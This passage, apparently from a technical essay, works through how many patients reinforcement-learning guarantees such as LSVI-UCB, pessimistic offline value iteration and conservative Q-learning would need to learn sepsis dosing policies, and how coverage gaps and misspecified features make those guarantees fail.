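The first term corresponds to d²H³/ε² patients. It matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than those factors for every linear MDP.

### Counting the patients

If a hospital accepts a loss of 10 per cent of the largest possible total reward, then ε = 1.8 when H = 18. For ten features, the LSVI-UCB bound gives 1,000 × 104,976 / 3.24, or 32.4 million patients. The table repeats the calculation for other step lengths, leaving out constants and logarithms. Its third column uses 750 states and 25 actions, as in the "AI Clinician", a 2018 sepsis study.

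| Step | H | Table of 750 states and 25 actions | LSVI-UCB, d = 10 | LSVI-UCB++, d = 10, first term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 | 16.9 million | 8.1 million | 90,000 |
| 4 hours | 18 | 33.8 million | 32.4 million | 180,000 |
| 2 hours | 36 | 67.5 million | 130 million | 360,000 |
| 1 hour | 72 | 135 million | 518 million | 720,000 |

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, assembled a cohort of 18,377 intensive-care stays from a public database. The LSVI-UCB bound for four-hour steps requires about 1,760 times as many. With 18,377 patients, the bound is vacuous because it permits an average loss of 76 points when the maximum possible loss is 18. Even this comparison overstates how useful the records are, because the theorem assumes the algorithm chooses every dose, whereas doctors chose the doses in the cohort.

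The much smaller requirements in the last column leave out the term d⁷H⁸. For H = 18 that term is about 10¹⁷, so bringing its average per patient below 1.8 takes about 60 quadrillion patients. Theorists call such a requirement a burn-in cost. At any sample size a hospital could reach, the sharper theorem is vacuous and the older one gives the better bound. ELEANOR, the algorithm from the previous section that nobody knows how to run efficiently, would need about 3.2 million patients by the same arithmetic.

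Burn-in requirements can sometimes be a fault of the method. In tabular problems, the UCB-VI algorithm has an extra regret term of S²AH³, which would take 46 billion patients to average out in the 750-state example. Chen and colleagues present a successor, MVP, that reaches the SAH³/ε² rate without that term.

### Mistakes with units

Jin and colleagues let each decision earn up to 1, so the total reward can reach H. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead caps the total for the whole episode at 1, and on that scale the LSVI-UCB bound requires d³H²/ε² patients. This formula gives 32.4 million patients when ε is 0.1, the same number that Jin and colleagues' formula gives when ε is 1.8.

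Putting 0.1 into the first formula gives 10.5 billion patients, which is 324 times the correct number because H² = 324. That is the answer for a loss of 0.1 out of 18, or only 0.6 per cent. Putting 1.8 into the second formula gives 100,000 patients. This mistake is more dangerous because it makes a large hospital network's records look sufficient.

Patients and decisions are also easy to confuse. In the tabular case, SAH³/ε² is the number of patients and SAH⁴/ε² is the number of decisions, since each patient involves H decisions. Jin and colleagues write that d³H³/ε² episodes are enough, which would be 1.8 million patients here, but their regret bound implies H times as many episodes.

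### Rewards at the end, discounting and "horizon-free" bounds

Many sepsis studies give a reward only at the end, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. The total reward is then at most 1 however long the stay, so LSVI-UCB can use a bonus H times smaller. The number of patients required becomes d³H²/ε², which is again 32.4 million when ε is 0.1. An end-only reward doesn't shorten the chain of regressions, because survival outcomes still affect the estimates for the first step only through the regressions for all the later steps.

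A 10 per cent loss on this scale means ten percentage points of survival, but only 5.9 per cent of the patients in Sun and Tang's cohort died. A policy that met the guarantee could therefore have a higher death rate than the care those patients actually received, even if the best policy would have saved everyone. Reducing the permitted loss to one percentage point raises the requirement to 3.24 billion patients.

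A discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so distant rewards count for less. Steier treats 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Replacing 18 with 10 in the formula lowers the requirement from 32.4 million to 10 million. But with this discount, survival at three days (18 steps) counts for only 15 per cent of its full value, so the lower requirement applies to a different problem, in which that outcome has little weight.

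Another way to reduce the count is to assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every decision. Data from all H steps can then be pooled, which for tables removes one factor of H and leaves SAH²/ε². For a loss of 10 per cent of H, this is 100 patients per cell of the table, whatever the horizon. The assumption means that a patient on day three responds to a dose exactly as a patient in the same state did on day one. Including the time since admission in the state can make this true, but it multiplies the number of states by H, so the number of patients needed again depends on the horizon.

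"Horizon-free" bounds rest on this assumption and on a total reward of at most 1. Zhang, Lee and colleagues proved one for linear MDPs, with regret of order d^5.5·√K + d^6.5 and only logarithmic dependence on H. With ten features and ε = 0.1, this bound requires about ten trillion patients. It improves on the LSVI-UCB bound only when H exceeds d⁴, which is 10,000 decisions for ten features, and the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

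*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes even the logarithm of H from the bound for tables. The requirement becomes SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε. The first term is the best possible, and for the two-state patient with two doses it is 400. The second term is 20,480 for the same patient, and about 10²⁸ for 750 states and 25 actions. An older bound that the paper lists has S²A in place of S⁸A³ but multiplies both terms by log H. On the two-state problem, it gives about 1,400 patients at H = 18. Removing the horizon completely therefore matters for theory or for extremely long episodes, but it makes the bound worse for three days of treatment.

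### One, two, four or eight hours

Sun and Tang list thirteen earlier studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis, ten of which used only four-hour steps, which the AI Clinician made popular. They then compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. Each record covered up to 28 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis and up to 52 hours after it. A neural network summarised the patient's history at each step, and a policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death.

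The learning method, batch-constrained Q-learning, is restricted to doses that the clinicians were reasonably likely to give. One version estimated that likelihood from the most similar recorded cases, and the other used a neural network. To compare policies fairly, Sun and Tang translated each policy's doses to the other step lengths and scored it on held-out records divided at all four lengths. No patient was treated under any of the policies, so the score estimates survival by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's.

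With the similar-cases version and hourly test records, the policies learned at one, two, four and eight hours scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3. The clinicians scored 94.1. The four-hour policy's score was based on an effective sample size of only 26 patients, below Sun and Tang's cutoff. On four-hourly records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall.

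The evidence for that ranking is thin. On the hourly records, the 95 per cent intervals overlapped, at 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. The ranking also changed for the neural-network policies, with the four-hour policy doing best on eight-hourly records. For the similar-cases policies, the effective sample size was at most 50 on hourly records but more than 300 on eight-hourly ones, because the weights multiply at every step and hourly records have more steps. For the neural-network policies, it varied more, from 16 to 160 on hourly records and from 49 to 431 on eight-hourly ones.

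Sun and Tang also used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 at every step length during learning, so survival after 72 hours kept 83 per cent of its value with four-hour steps but 49 per cent with hourly ones. The policies were therefore trained for slightly different objectives.

Going from eight-hour to one-hour steps multiplies the LSVI-UCB requirement by 64, but the estimated survival in this study changed by only a few points, and not consistently in one direction. H is partly the analyst's choice, so an analyst could shrink the bound by choosing coarser steps. With a single decision for all three days, it falls to 100,000 patients. But the bound compares the learned policy only with the best policy that acts at the same intervals, so it leaves out any harm to patients from not adjusting the dose between decisions. Coarse steps can also distort the records, as a later section explains.

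Shorter steps have an advantage that the sample-size formula ignores, because the near future is easier to predict. The network's mean squared prediction error was 0.23 for one-hour steps and 0.44 for eight-hour steps. Shorter steps may therefore reduce the misspecification error ζ, but ζ would have to fall eightfold to keep the ζdH² term from the previous section informative. Prediction error, which is a different measure from ζ, fell only by about half.

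### Are real problems easier?

All these sample sizes are large enough for the worst process that meets the theorem's conditions, and a real ward may be much easier. Chen and colleagues show how large the difference can be when each patient needs only one decision. For two doses whose average rewards differ by 0.3, a million patients and δ = 0.01, their worst-case bound on the total loss is about 64,000, including constants and logarithms, whereas the bound that uses the gap between the doses is about 1,100. The second bound is smaller because the learner soon identifies the worse dose and stops giving it.

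Low variance also reduces the amount of data needed. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a bound for tabular problems in which the number of episodes needed is proportional to the problem's actual variance, with a matching lower bound. In Sun and Tang's cohort the variance of survival was 0.056, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for any yes-or-no outcome, so the same ε might require between four and five times fewer patients. But variance is low here because few patients die, and when deaths are rare, a guarantee needs a smaller ε to be useful. Reducing ε from ten percentage points to one requires 100 times as many patients.

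Assuming more structure can reduce the number of episodes further. *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs* (2025) also assumes linear structure in how the state evolves, and about dH²/ε² episodes are then enough. If both papers scale rewards the same way, that is 32,400 times fewer episodes than LSVI-UCB needs, which comes to 1,000 patients in the example.

This defence works well against the 32.4 million, which is partly an artefact of one algorithm and its proof. It is weaker against the 180,000 in the last column of the table, because the matching lower bound means that some linear MDPs require a sample of that order. To justify a smaller sample, a hospital has to show that its ward is not one of them, which requires knowing the gap between doses, the variance under good treatment or the form of the dynamics. All of these are unknown before learning starts, and measuring the gap means giving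 some patients the worse dose. Steier also lists finding the best policy with gap-dependent sample sizes as an open problem when features replace a tabular representation. A hospital that relies on its ward being easy also loses the theorem's main attraction, that it holds for every ward meeting the stated conditions.

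## What does an offline guarantee say when the data lack the policy's actions?

LSVI-UCB overrates any dose that few patients have received, but it then gives that dose to the next patient and uses the outcome to lower its estimate. A learner that works from hospital records can also overrate a rare dose, but it gets no data from new patients before deployment, so the error goes into the policy.

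### Why rare treatments look good

Suppose treatment A cures 70 per cent of patients, and the records contain 1,000 people who received it, 700 of whom recovered. Treatment B cures 50 per cent, and the records contain two people who received it. If both recovered, which has probability 0.25, B's estimated cure rate is 100 per cent, and a learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimate gives B to everyone. Averaged over B's possible records, the learner's predicted cure rate is 77.5 per cent and its actual cure rate is 65 per cent, which is worse than the 70 per cent from always giving A.

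Each estimate is correct on average, but taking the maximum introduces bias, because the learner picks B only when B's two patients were lucky. With ten treatments like B, the probability that at least one has a perfect record is 94 per cent. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors in the data. (Ying Jin, the first author, is not the Jin of the LSVI-UCB bound.) The problem grows over several decisions, because lucky results for one dose can raise the estimates for every earlier decision that leads to it.

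The remedy is to rank treatments by the lower end of a confidence interval. A standard 95 per cent interval extends 0.04 either side of the estimate for A and 0.96 for B. The lower ends are 0.66 and 0.04, so the learner chooses A. Jiang and Xie show that, if the intervals contain the true rates, the loss relative to any treatment is at most the gap between that treatment's true rate and its lower end. This gap is at most 0.09 for A but could be nearly 1 for B. If B cured 90 per cent of patients, the learner would still choose A and give up 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

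### Three measures of coverage

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of decisions at which policy π meets state s and gives dose a, and d^D(s, a) the same share in the records. The concentrability coefficient of π is

C_π = the maximum over s and a of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Jiang and Xie's error bounds are proportional to √(C_π/n), where n is the number of records, so a policy with C_π = 20 needs 20 times as many records as one with C_π = 1 to get the same bound.

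Methods that rank policies by plain estimates need *all-policy coverage*, because a lucky overestimate could put any policy first. Such coverage can be impossible to achieve. In the dosing tree described earlier, where every sequence of doses leads to its own state, with two doses and 18 decisions some policy has a C of at least 262,144, however the hospital collects its data. In a linear MDP there is always a data set for which C is at most d times the number of actions, or 250 for ten features and 25 doses, but a hospital with existing records cannot choose that data set.

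*Single-policy coverage* needs a finite C_π only for the policy used as the standard of comparison. *Feature-space coverage*, the milder measure for linear features, also has a formula. With Σ_π the average of φφᵀ under the policy and Σ_D the same average in the records, it is

the maximum over directions u of (uᵀΣ_π u) / (uᵀΣ_D u)

If every pair of state and dose has its own feature, this equals C_π. Otherwise it can be much smaller. Suppose half the recorded patients received 1 unit of a drug and half received 3 units, and the features are a constant and the dose:

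| Dose the policy gives everyone | C_π | Feature-space coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | infinite | 1 |
| 3 units | 2 | 2 |
| 4 units | infinite | 5 |
| 10 units | infinite | 65 |

By this measure, the records cover even a dose of 10 units, which no patient has received, but that dose requires 65 times as much data. This figure holds only if the straight line is right, which is the subject of the next section.

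### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm of Jin, Yang and Wang runs the same backward regressions as LSVI-UCB, but only once, on a finished set of records. It subtracts the term β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) from each prediction as a penalty, where LSVI-UCB adds it as a bonus, and β is again of the order of dH. At decision h, it clips the resulting score to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining decisions can earn. It then chooses the dose with the highest score in each state and uses that score as the state's estimated value in the regression for the preceding decision.

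If the process is a linear MDP and the records come from it, then with high probability the learned policy's loss is at most

2β Σ_h E_π⋆[√(φ(s_h, a_h)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s_h, a_h))]

The expectation E_π⋆ is over the patients that the best policy π⋆ would produce. The bound therefore depends on how often the records contain the actions the best policy would take for those patients, and gaps elsewhere in the records do not affect it.

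First, β is large enough for the penalty to exceed the regression's error at every state and dose, so no score is too high and the learned policy is worth at least its estimated value. Second, the learner always picks the dose with the highest score, so that estimated value is at least the true value of π⋆ minus twice the penalties along the path of π⋆. Jin, Yang and Wang state the bound only for the best policy, but neither step uses the fact that π⋆ is best. The same argument therefore shows that the learned policy does at least as well as *any* policy π, minus twice the penalties that π would incur. This bound is informative only for policies that the records cover well. Jiang and Xie prove a similar guarantee for a related method with general function classes.

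A pessimistic learner can recommend a treatment the doctors rarely gave, provided the records contain enough examples of it. For the two-state patient at low pressure at the fifth decision, a large dose is worth 0.8 and a small one 0.5. If β = 24 and the records contain a million such moments, with doctors giving the large dose in 2 per cent of them, the scores are about 0.63 for the large dose and 0.48 for the small one, ignoring errors from the sixth decision. The learner therefore recommends the large dose. With 100,000 such moments in the same proportions, the scores are 0.26 and 0.42, and it recommends the small dose.

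Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, some linear MDP and data set make the expected loss at least a constant times the sum in the bound, without the factor β. They call their method minimax optimal up to factors of d and H, but with ten features and 18 decisions β is about 180. They can reduce β to the order of √d·H by using different patients for each of the H regressions. Each regression then has only 1/H of the records, so the bound improves only when there are more features than decisions. Here the bound would be about a third larger.

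If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound requires C times as many patients as the LSVI-UCB bound. In the running example, setting C to 20 raises the requirement to 648 million patients.

### When the best dose is missing

Now suppose the doctors gave every patient the small dose. The best policy gives the large dose at low pressure, so its C is infinite. The bound stays finite because the ridge penalty acts like one imaginary observation in every direction. For a patient who arrives with low pressure, the first decision alone adds 2 × 24 = 48 to the bound, although the largest possible loss is 6. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) states this rule explicitly in its tabular version, where a state-action pair with no records receives the same penalty as a pair with one. A program that evaluates the bound would therefore return a finite number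 and raise no error.

The algorithm still returns a policy. It predicts 0 for the unseen large dose, subtracts 24 and clips the score back to 0. With unlimited records of the small dose, it gives small doses wherever the choice affects the total reward. For a patient who arrives with low pressure, this policy is worth 3.62, the same as current practice and 0.73 less than the best policy's 4.35. The theorem's bound on the loss relative to the best policy is too loose to be useful, though its bound relative to the doctors' policy is almost exact.

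This failure leaves patients no worse off than before, but guaranteeing even that takes a lot of data. Records always cover the policy that produced them with C = 1, so the bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the doctors' is the same as the LSVI-UCB bound. For a cohort as small as Sun and Tang's, that bound is vacuous, so the theorem doesn't rule out a policy far worse than the doctors' own.

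Very large penalties can even lead the learner to choose untried doses. At the fifth decision, when pressure is low, the small dose is worth 0.5, and its penalty exceeds 0.5 until about 2,300 recorded patients have received it in that situation. With fewer patients, clipping gives both the small dose and the untried large dose a score of 0. Choosing the highest score does not break this tie, so the program should favour recorded doses when scores are equal.

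### When the penalty is too small

A penalty that is too small causes the harmful failure, in which the policy acts confidently where it has no data. In the example with treatments A and B, the penalty based on the 95 per cent interval subtracts 1.36/√n from each estimate. If B's two patients both recovered, the learner still narrowly rejects B with a third of that penalty but gives B to everyone with a quarter of it.

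An analyst has a reason to cut the penalty, because with β at its theoretical size and a realistic number of patients, clipping can reduce every score to zero and make the result useless. Choosing the β with the highest predicted value does not work, because a smaller penalty never lowers a prediction, so the procedure would lead to β = 0. Once β is too small to cover the regression's error, the theorem no longer applies, even though the predicted values look better. A later section examines how learned sepsis policies handled rare treatments.

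### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is among the most widely used offline methods. It applies pessimism without computing a confidence interval. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, the learner looks for the function f that minimises

the average over the records of [f(s) − f(s, a)] + λ[f(s, a) − estimated backup]²

Here f(s) is the value f assigns to the learner's own choice in state s, and f(s, a) is the value of the recorded action. The first bracket penalizes high values for actions the learner prefers to the recorded ones. The second keeps f close to satisfying the Bellman equation. A large λ therefore means weak pessimism.

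For a single decision one can solve this by setting the derivative to zero:

f(a) = estimated reward of a − (π(a)/q(a) − 1)/(2λ)

where π(a) is the learned policy's probability of giving a, and q(a) is the share of records that contain a. The penalty depends on this share and not on the number of records. If 2 of 1,002 patients received B, a policy that gives B to everyone incurs a penalty of 250/λ. If 2 million of 1.002 billion patients received B, the penalty is still 250/λ, although the records now determine B's cure rate almost exactly. The penalty in pessimistic value iteration would shrink a thousandfold. With λ above about 835, CQL gives B to everyone on the strength of two lucky patients.

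The proof of Jin, Yang and Wang needs a penalty at least as large as the estimation error, and nothing in CQL's formula ensures this. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier analyses of CQL covered only tables. Their own theorem, the first for general function classes, limits the loss to the order of

(H⁴/α²) × (λH²L/n + HC/λ)

where L is a logarithmic term for the size of the function class and α is the weight of a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. The theorem assumes realisability, Bellman completeness and exact minimisation, and it measures loss against the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. With a fixed λ the term HC/λ never shrinks, however many records there are. To make the bound go to zero, the user must increase λ roughly as √n, and the ideal λ depends on C, which is unknown. For 18 decisions, with α, C and L all set to 1 and the ideal λ, the bound falls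 below 18 only after about 800 billion records. If C is infinite, the theorem gives no bound at all.

### Several value functions that fit the data

Pessimistic value iteration assumes a linear MDP. The construction behind Liu and colleagues' negative result, mentioned earlier, shows what can go wrong under weaker assumptions when the data cover only the best policy.

We can retell it with drugs. A patient first receives drug u or drug v, one of which scores 0.5 on average and the other 0.5 + Δ. The better drug leads to condition B and the other to condition A, each through one of many intermediate states. The standard treatment earns 1 in condition B and 0 in condition A. In condition A, one of two untried treatments earns 1 and the other −2. A doctor who knew which untried treatment works would earn 1 in either condition, so the optimal Q-function gives every intermediate state the same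 value and contains no information about which drug leads to which condition.

A careful learner avoids the untried treatments and so needs to reach condition B. If it guesses between u and v, it loses about half a point on average, however small the difference Δ between them. In most problems, a learner that fails to separate two actions that differ by Δ loses only Δ. With records of unconnected single steps, the learner must either detect Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or find the same intermediate state in two records, which takes about √S records when there are S states. To keep its loss to at most ε, it needs on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε records. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, that is a million divided by ε, although C is only 2. Learners that have whole patient histories fail on a longer version of the example. But Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra proved in 2024 that the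 same assumptions do suffice for linear function classes.

Liu and colleagues also found that a common form of pessimism can choose the riskier action. Suppose two value functions fit the data. The first gives action x a value of 1 and action y a value of 0, while the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Many methods adopt the function whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and so choose y. If the first function is true, that choice loses 1. A learner that instead compares the worst case of each action chooses x and loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' algorithm extends this approach to long sequences.

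They split the loss into an estimation error and the cost of choosing a policy while several value functions still fit. Any of three conditions limits the cost of choosing:

- a clear gap between the best action and the rest;
- for continuous doses, a value that falls measurably as the dose moves away from the best one;
- a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

Each of three conditions limits the estimation error. The first is Bellman completeness. The second is that a function class contains the ratio of the best policy's frequencies to those in the data. The third is a structural condition called low Bellman rank, which also requires data specially collected to include two independent records from each logged policy. Pairing any of these with a condition on choosing makes learning feasible, and seven of the nine pairings are new.

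Few of these conditions hold automatically on a hospital ward. In the bound that uses the gap, the number of records needed grows roughly as 1/Δ², so a gap of 0.01 between two doses requires about 900 times as many records as a gap of 0.3. With the KL penalty, the number grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, but the guarantee then compares the learned policy only with the best policy under the penalised objective.

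The weaker assumptions also undermine the guarantee of matching *any* covered policy. Liu and colleagues modify the drug example so that u and v differ by a constant 0.1 and the policy to match is the one that reaches condition B and gives the standard treatment. The data cover this policy, and the learner can easily tell which drug has the higher immediate score. But the number of records it needs to tell which drug leads to condition B still grows with the number of states. A learner could match current practice by imitating it, but when only the best Q-function is realisable, no algorithm can be guaranteed to match every better policy that the records cover.

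## Why do wrong features and thin data make each other worse?

Suppose the true harm of a drug at dose x is x²/100, and doctors accept a harm of at most 0.5. The highest safe dose is then 7.1. The records contain equal numbers of patients at doses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The learner's only feature is the dose, so it fits a straight line through the origin. Least squares gives a slope of 0.033, and at the recorded doses the line is off by at most 0.027, which looks like a good fit. But the line reaches 0.5 only at dose 15, so the learner treats every dose up to 15 as safe, even though the true harm at dose 15 is 2.25. More patients at doses 0 to 4 would shrink the confidence interval around the line but would not correct this error.

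Neither fault causes this damage alone. Suppose the learner had the right feature, x², and individual measurements scattered around the true harm with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10,000 patients at the same five doses, the 95 per cent confidence interval would lie entirely below 0.5 up to dose 6.9, which is close to the true limit. If instead the learner kept the wrong feature but had equal numbers of patients at every whole-number dose from 0 to 15, its fitted line would have a slope of 0.116 and reach 0.5 at dose 4.3. Some patients would get less than they could safely take, but none would get a dangerous dose.

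### How far regression can magnify an error

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, studied this interaction for a single regression. In their setting, a given patient and dose have the same expected outcome in the records and at deployment, but the mix of patients and doses changes. C is again the largest ratio between the new mix and the recorded one. The learner chooses among a finite set F of candidate functions, one of which lies within ζ of the truth everywhere. For ordinary least squares with n records, the mean squared error at deployment is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

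Cζ² + C log(|F|/δ)/n

The second term is the usual error from thin data and shrinks as records accumulate, but the first term does not. Amortila and colleagues call the first term misspecification amplification because it is larger than ζ², the squared error of the candidate closest to the truth.

They also proved that least squares can do this badly. Suppose a hospital has two candidate formulas for a patient's risk. The first is off by 0.05 for every patient. The second is exact for 99 patients in 100 and off by slightly less than 0.5 for the remaining one, who has a rare condition. The average squared error on the records is 0.0025 for the first formula and slightly less for the second, so least squares picks the second. If the hospital then uses that formula only for patients with the rare condition, C is 100 and the squared error is almost 0.25, almost a hundred times as large as the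 first formula's.

Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares the candidates in pairs. For each pair, it uses only the records on which the two predictions differ by at least a threshold such as 3ζ, and measures how much worse one candidate fits those records than the other. It then picks the candidate whose worst result across these comparisons is smallest. The two risk formulas differ by only 0.05 for ordinary patients, below the threshold of 0.15, so those records are excluded. On the rare patients, the second formula fits clearly worse. The method's squared error at deployment is at most 17ζ² plus a statistical term of the same order as before. With enough records, that bound is 0.0425 in the example, compared with 0.25 for least squares.

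The guarantee requires C to be finite and one candidate to be within ζ of the truth at every point the deployed policy could reach, and a hospital may not meet these conditions. The dose example fails the first condition because nobody in the records received 15 units. The records can also make ζ look too small. In the same example, the best straight line through the origin is off by 0.027 over doses 0 to 4 but by 0.39 over doses 0 to 15. If a candidate is close to the truth only on average over the records, no method that outputs one of the candidates can avoid the amplification in general. The threshold should be close to 3ζ, although Amortila and colleagues also give a version that chooses it from the data. They know of no efficient way to carry out the search.

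### Coverage through features

Amortila and colleagues use their regression in an offline learning algorithm for discounted rewards. The standard version of that algorithm has a long-run loss on the order of √C·ζ/(1 − γ), and their version removes the √C factor. Ignoring constants, for C = 100, ζ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 10, this reduces the loss from 1 to 0.1 out of a possible 10. Their theorem assumes that Bellman completeness holds to within ζ everywhere and that the records cover every policy the candidate functions could produce.

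The improvement disappears if the data meet only the weaker condition of covering the feature directions. In the previous section's example, half the patients received 1 unit of a drug and half received 3, and a policy of giving everyone 10 units had a feature-space coverage of 65. Suppose the true effect is within ζ of some straight line at every dose, and is ζ above it at 1 unit and ζ below it at 3 units. The regression passes through both recorded points, so at 10 units it is 8ζ below the line. The true effect there may be ζ above the line, so the total error could be 9ζ.

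No other method could guarantee a smaller error from these records, because the outcomes at 1 and 3 units are equally consistent with a true effect at 10 units that is 9ζ above the fitted line and one that is 9ζ below it. Amortila and colleagues explain that, in general, a long-run error of the order of ζ times the square root of the feature-space coverage is unavoidable. Here that square root is about 8.

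### Inherent Bellman error without new data

When a problem involves several decisions, the relevant error is the inherent Bellman error, I. This is the largest distance between the Bellman backup of a linear function and the linear function closest to that backup, with values again scaled to lie between −1 and 1. In online learning, the loss from this error grows in proportion to I.

Offline, the loss grows with the square root of I. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave an efficient algorithm whose expected loss relative to any reference policy is at most

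(coverage of that policy) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√I + 1/√n)

They also proved that no offline algorithm can improve on √I, even in problems with two features, two decisions and four actions. If I is 0.0001, it contributes on the order of 0.0001 to the loss online and 0.01 offline. Cutting the offline contribution to a tenth would require features with a hundredth of the error.

A choice between two drugs shows where the square root comes from. Each drug's reward has a known part, which is close to 1 for both, and an unknown part, which is +1 for one drug and −1 for the other. The learner can't tell from the records which drug has the +1. Doctors who choose by coin toss get an average reward of about 1, because the unknown parts cancel. The records count as covering this policy because coverage is measured only by a policy's average feature vector, where the unknown parts also cancel.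 A learner that always picks the drug with the larger known part may get almost no reward if that drug has the −1. The known parts differ only by about I, and which one is larger depends on a detail of the patient's state that an error of I can hide.

The learner could toss a coin whenever the known parts are nearly equal, but this loses reward when the difference is real. Golowich and Moitra therefore build a series of states in which the difference rises in steps of about I until it reaches about √I. The learner has to toss a coin in the states with the smallest differences and choose in those with the largest. But an error of I is enough to confuse each state with its neighbours, so the learner must treat them almost alike. With I = 0.0001 the series has about 100 states, and whatever the learner does, it loses on the order of 0.01 in some version of the problem.

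The coin-tossing doctors in this construction are not following the best possible policy. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be proportional to I if the records covered the best policy. Their upper bound is far too large to be useful for three days of dosing. With ten features, 18 decisions and a coverage parameter of 18, its first term is about 20,500√I, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming the smallest possible limit on the size of the weights. The total reward has a range of 1 on this scale, and the first term is smaller than that only if I is below about 2.4 billionths.

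### Errors that multiply at each decision

Features can express every policy's value exactly and still have a large inherent Bellman error. This happens in the exponential lower bound of Wang and colleagues from the first section, where the data also spread evenly over the features.

For ten features, the construction has six states at each decision. The records include five of them, each with its own features, but never the sixth. The sixth state's feature vector is the sum of five recorded vectors, divided by √5 to give it length 1 like the others. Because Q-functions are linear in the features, the sixth state's value must be the sum of the corresponding five values divided by √5. If those five values are equal, the sixth state's value is √5 (about 2.24) times their shared value.

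In every state, one of the two actions leads to the unrecorded state at the next decision. To value that action, the learner must estimate the unrecorded state's value from the recorded ones and carry the result back a step. All five recorded states then have the same error, so it does not average out when the learner adds up their values for the next step back. Each step multiplies the error by √5, so it grows 125-fold over six decisions and about two-million-fold over 18.

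At the last decision, patients in the recorded states receive a reward of +1 or −1, and the average is either 0 or a tiny positive number, which is 0.008 when there are six decisions. A patient who starts in the unrecorded state then has a value of 0 in the first case and 125 × 0.008 = 1 in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires detecting an average of 0.008 in noise of size 1, which takes about 1/0.008² records, or about 16,000, as given earlier. The rewards at earlier decisions don't help, because they are always zero in the recorded states.

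Brantley and Kakade, in *RL with Linear Features*, compare this with the case where Bellman completeness holds. In that case, the backup of a slightly wrong linear function is still linear, so the regression reproduces it and the old error passes back a step without growing. Without completeness, least squares still keeps the average squared error over the records small, but the next step back may depend on a state where the error is much larger than average. In the worst case, the error grows by a factor of √d per decision. Brantley and Kakade also point out that the least-squares estimate is unbiased here. If many hospitals ran the same study, the average of their estimates would be correct, but each hospital's own estimate could be far off.

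Either better data or better features would solve the problem. The construction has only 108 states for 18 decisions, so a learner that could visit all of them would need no features. With the existing records, the required sample size would be polynomial in d and H if the features satisfied a form of completeness for the policy being evaluated. Wang and colleagues also show that realisability is enough if the policy's features stay close to the recorded ones. They measure the distance at each decision with a factor of at least 1, and their error bound contains the product of these factors. Over 18 decisions, the product is 5.6 if every factor is 1.1 and 262,144 if every factor is 2.

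Features that only sort patients into groups avoid the multiplication in another way. Jiang and Xie explain that regression on these features predicts the average outcome in each group, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that went into it. An error therefore can't grow when the regression carries it back a step. However, the learner can't extrapolate from one group to another. If each dose had its own group, the learner would have no prediction for dose 15, and the gap in the records would be obvious. The coverage condition also changes to require that the records cover the policy in a simplified process that treats all members of a group alike.

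### Perfect feedback and full coverage

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that these failures can occur even when the data are noiseless and well chosen. The learner chooses the best places to collect data in advance and then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities there, as if it had infinitely many records at each. The features express the relevant Q-function exactly. In a problem with d features and a fixed number of decisions H, dH well-chosen observations are then enough, or 180 for ten features and 18 decisions. But in problems with no fixed end and rewards discounted by a factor γ, the number can be about (1/(1 − γ))^d. For γ = 0.9 and ten features, that is ten billion.

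This happens because a reward gives only the difference between a state's value and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a single feature has an unknown weight θ, a state with feature 0.9 leads to a state with feature 1, and γ is 0.9. The Bellman equation is then 0.9θ = r + 0.9 × 1 × θ, so the reward r is zero whatever θ is, and repeated observations of this state give no information about θ. In Zanette's constructions, the informative observations lie in a tiny region of feature space. An online learner can find that region by following the transitions it sees, but a learner that must choose its data in advance would need exponentially many points to be sure of hitting it.

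C is infinite in Wang and colleagues' construction because one state at each decision never appears in the records. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a small C is not enough either. In their problems, C is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, which together include the value function of every policy. The learner still needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. If a patient is described by 20 readings with ten levels each, there are 10²⁰ possible states, so the learner needs about 4.6 million records, ignoring constants.

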